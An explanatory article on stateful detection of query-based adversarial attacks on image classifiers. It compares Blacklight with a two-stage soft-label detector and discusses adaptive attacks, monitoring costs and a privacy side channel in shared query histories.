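Similarity alone can't distinguish an attack from a fixed camera that sends nearly the same picture every few seconds. *Enhancing Stateful Detection of Adversarial Attacks with Soft-labels' Temporality* (Lee, Fang and Chang, June 2026) proposes adding a second test that uses soft labels, the classifier's confidence in each possible label. The operator can see these scores even if users see only the final answer.

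The first stage groups similar queries, much as Blacklight does. Once a group reaches 15 queries, the second stage checks whether its confidence scores depend on earlier ones. They usually do in an attack, because each new query builds on earlier answers, whereas the scores for a series of camera stills mostly vary at random. Lee and colleagues test for this dependence with the standard Ljung–Box test and call a group an attack if dependence at least as strong would arise by chance less than 2.5% of the time.

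The team hid the first 50 queries of each attack among 7,000 benign images, 2,000 of which were camera stills. Three of the five attacks, including HopSkipJump and the Boundary Attack, use only labels. The table gives averages over all five attacks. "Tuned" means the team adjusted Blacklight's settings for the best overall accuracy.

| Detector | CIFAR-10: attack queries detected | False alarms | ImageNet: attack queries detected | False alarms |
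|---|---|---|---|---|
| Blacklight | 97% | 31% | 91% | 42% |
| Blacklight, tuned | 67% | 0% | 54% | 0% |
| Two-stage detector | 100% | 0% | 100% | 6% |

Camera stills made up 29% of the innocent pictures, so Blacklight's 31% false-alarm rate on CIFAR-10 is about what it would be if Blacklight rejected every still and few other innocent pictures. Tuning removed the false alarms but also lost a third or more of the detections. The new detector mostly avoids this trade-off. Its false-alarm rate on ImageNet reached 9% for one attack, which Lee and colleagues attribute to photographs with similar backgrounds. Even at the average rate of 6%, it would wrongly flag about 420 of the 7,000 innocent pictures.

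The second stage needs evidence from multiple queries, so the detector usually identifies attacks later than Blacklight does. It identified them within 20 queries on average on CIFAR-10 and 45 on ImageNet, which is still early in a search that takes thousands of queries.

Some sequences from honest users could also fail the second test. If a member of the gardening site uploads a picture of the same bud every hour as it opens, the pictures are near-copies and the confidence in "flower" rises steadily. The camera stills in the experiment don't cover this case.

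### Why both sides need adaptive tests

Adaptive attacks, which take the detector into account, have weakened earlier versions of stateful detection, including Blacklight, just as they have weakened preprocessing and noise defenses. This makes results from standard attacks hard to interpret. Standard attacks aren't designed to avoid detection, so catching them only shows that stateful detection can work.

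Chen and colleagues tested their own detector against the unmodified attacks, then designed others that disguise each query so that it looks less like earlier ones. The best disguise reduced detections from 288 for the standard Boundary Attack to 97, and this version succeeded on 76% of pictures. Against a simpler detector that compared pixels directly, the same attack set off only 12 detections. Most of their detector's protection against this attack therefore came from how it measures similarity, and tests with only the standard attacks would not have revealed this.

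Disguising queries can make an attack slower and less likely to succeed. In one series of tests, stronger changes in brightness raised the number of queries from 13,500 to 24,500 and detections from 264 to 481, because the answers became less accurate. The same kind of disguise reduced the Boundary Attack's success rate from 100% to 2%. An adaptive attack can therefore fail because the defence is strong or because the researchers chose a poor adaptation, and the success rate alone isn't enough to tell which.

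Researchers also need to test new attacks against defences that expect them. A query count from an unmonitored classifier can make an attack look efficient even if monitoring would stop it after ten queries. It would be more useful to report total queries, flagged queries and detections together.

Li and colleagues believe that the defender has a lasting advantage, since an attack that must end close to the original picture has to submit some similar queries. That holds for searches that refine a picture step by step, but only the final picture has to be close to the original, and a transfer attack can find it without querying the target. It is still unknown how much an attacker can learn from queries that look unrelated. *Theoretically Principled Trade-Off for Stateful Defenses Against Query-Based Black-Box Attacks* notes that designers usually pick similarity measures and thresholds by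 experiment, and that the formal limits of the trade-off between detection and false alarms are poorly understood.

The two-stage detector has passed only part of such a test. Lee and colleagues ran an existing adaptive attack against the first stage alone, and it produced no successful image within 50,000 queries. The full detector raises an alarm only if a group of queries fails both stages, so an attack needs to pass just one of them, whereas it would have to pass every filter in a stack. The second stage reduces false alarms, but it can't make detection more likely unless the operator also makes the first stage stricter.

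To counter transfer attacks, Chen and colleagues combined their detector with a classifier trained on adversarial images from several other models. Two untargeted transfer attacks raised this classifier's error rate on CIFAR-10 from 14.6% to at most 16.4%, whereas they raised an ordinary classifier's from 7.8% to 59.1% and 73.8%. The extra training therefore prevented nearly all of the errors caused by transfer in this test, but it almost doubled the error rate on unaltered pictures.

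### What monitoring costs the operator

Storage is the smallest problem. A million full-size pictures take up about 150 gigabytes uncompressed, while Li and colleagues need 2 gigabytes for a million fingerprints. Speed matters more, because comparing one full-size picture directly with a million others took them 23 minutes, whereas Blacklight searched 100,000 fingerprints in a few milliseconds.

Operators must eventually delete old fingerprints, and an attacker can wait until they do. Li and colleagues simulated an attacker who stops after each rejection and resumes once the history is cleared. On CIFAR-10, the fastest attack needed 1,092 such resets on average, which would take three years if the operator cleared the history once a day. Chen and colleagues estimate that keeping each query for 100 hours in their own detector would make the best attack using one account take more than a year.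 Keeping fingerprints longer discourages waiting, but it requires operators to hold more information about users.

Making accounts harder to open makes an attack that needs dozens of them harder to carry out. The operator could ask for a phone number, a payment card or a fee, but every honest new user would have to meet the same requirement.

Honest members often upload near-copies too. If a member crops a plant label out of a refused photograph and tries again, the new upload resembles the start of an attack. Refusing it would prevent the correction that an informative refusal is meant to encourage. The site could allow a few near-copies before reacting, which would help honest members far more than an attacker who needs hundreds.

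#### A filter that reveals other people's uploads

A shared history creates a privacy problem because the filter's answer to one user depends on what others have submitted. In their work on privacy side channels, Debenedetti and colleagues tested this on Blacklight with 2,000 CIFAR-10 pictures. They submitted 1,000 of them as if they came from ordinary users, then uploaded all 2,000 as an outsider. The filter rejected every picture that had already been submitted and none of the others, so the outsider could tell exactly which pictures the users had submitted.

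The outsider needs the picture or a near copy, so the filter doesn't disclose unknown pictures, but it can confirm a suspicion. Suppose a neighbour has a photograph of a rare orchid and wants to know whether its owner has sent it to the gardening site for private identification. If the site would normally accept the picture, a refusal suggests that someone has already uploaded it. Using the same message for every refusal does little to prevent this, because the neighbour expects the picture to pass.

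Keeping a separate history for each account would close this leak, but an attacker could then spread a search over many accounts. Debenedetti and colleagues see this as a basic conflict between security and privacy. They suggest a filter might react only after a random number of similar queries instead of after the first, but they did not test how much privacy this would restore or how many extra queries it would give an attacker.
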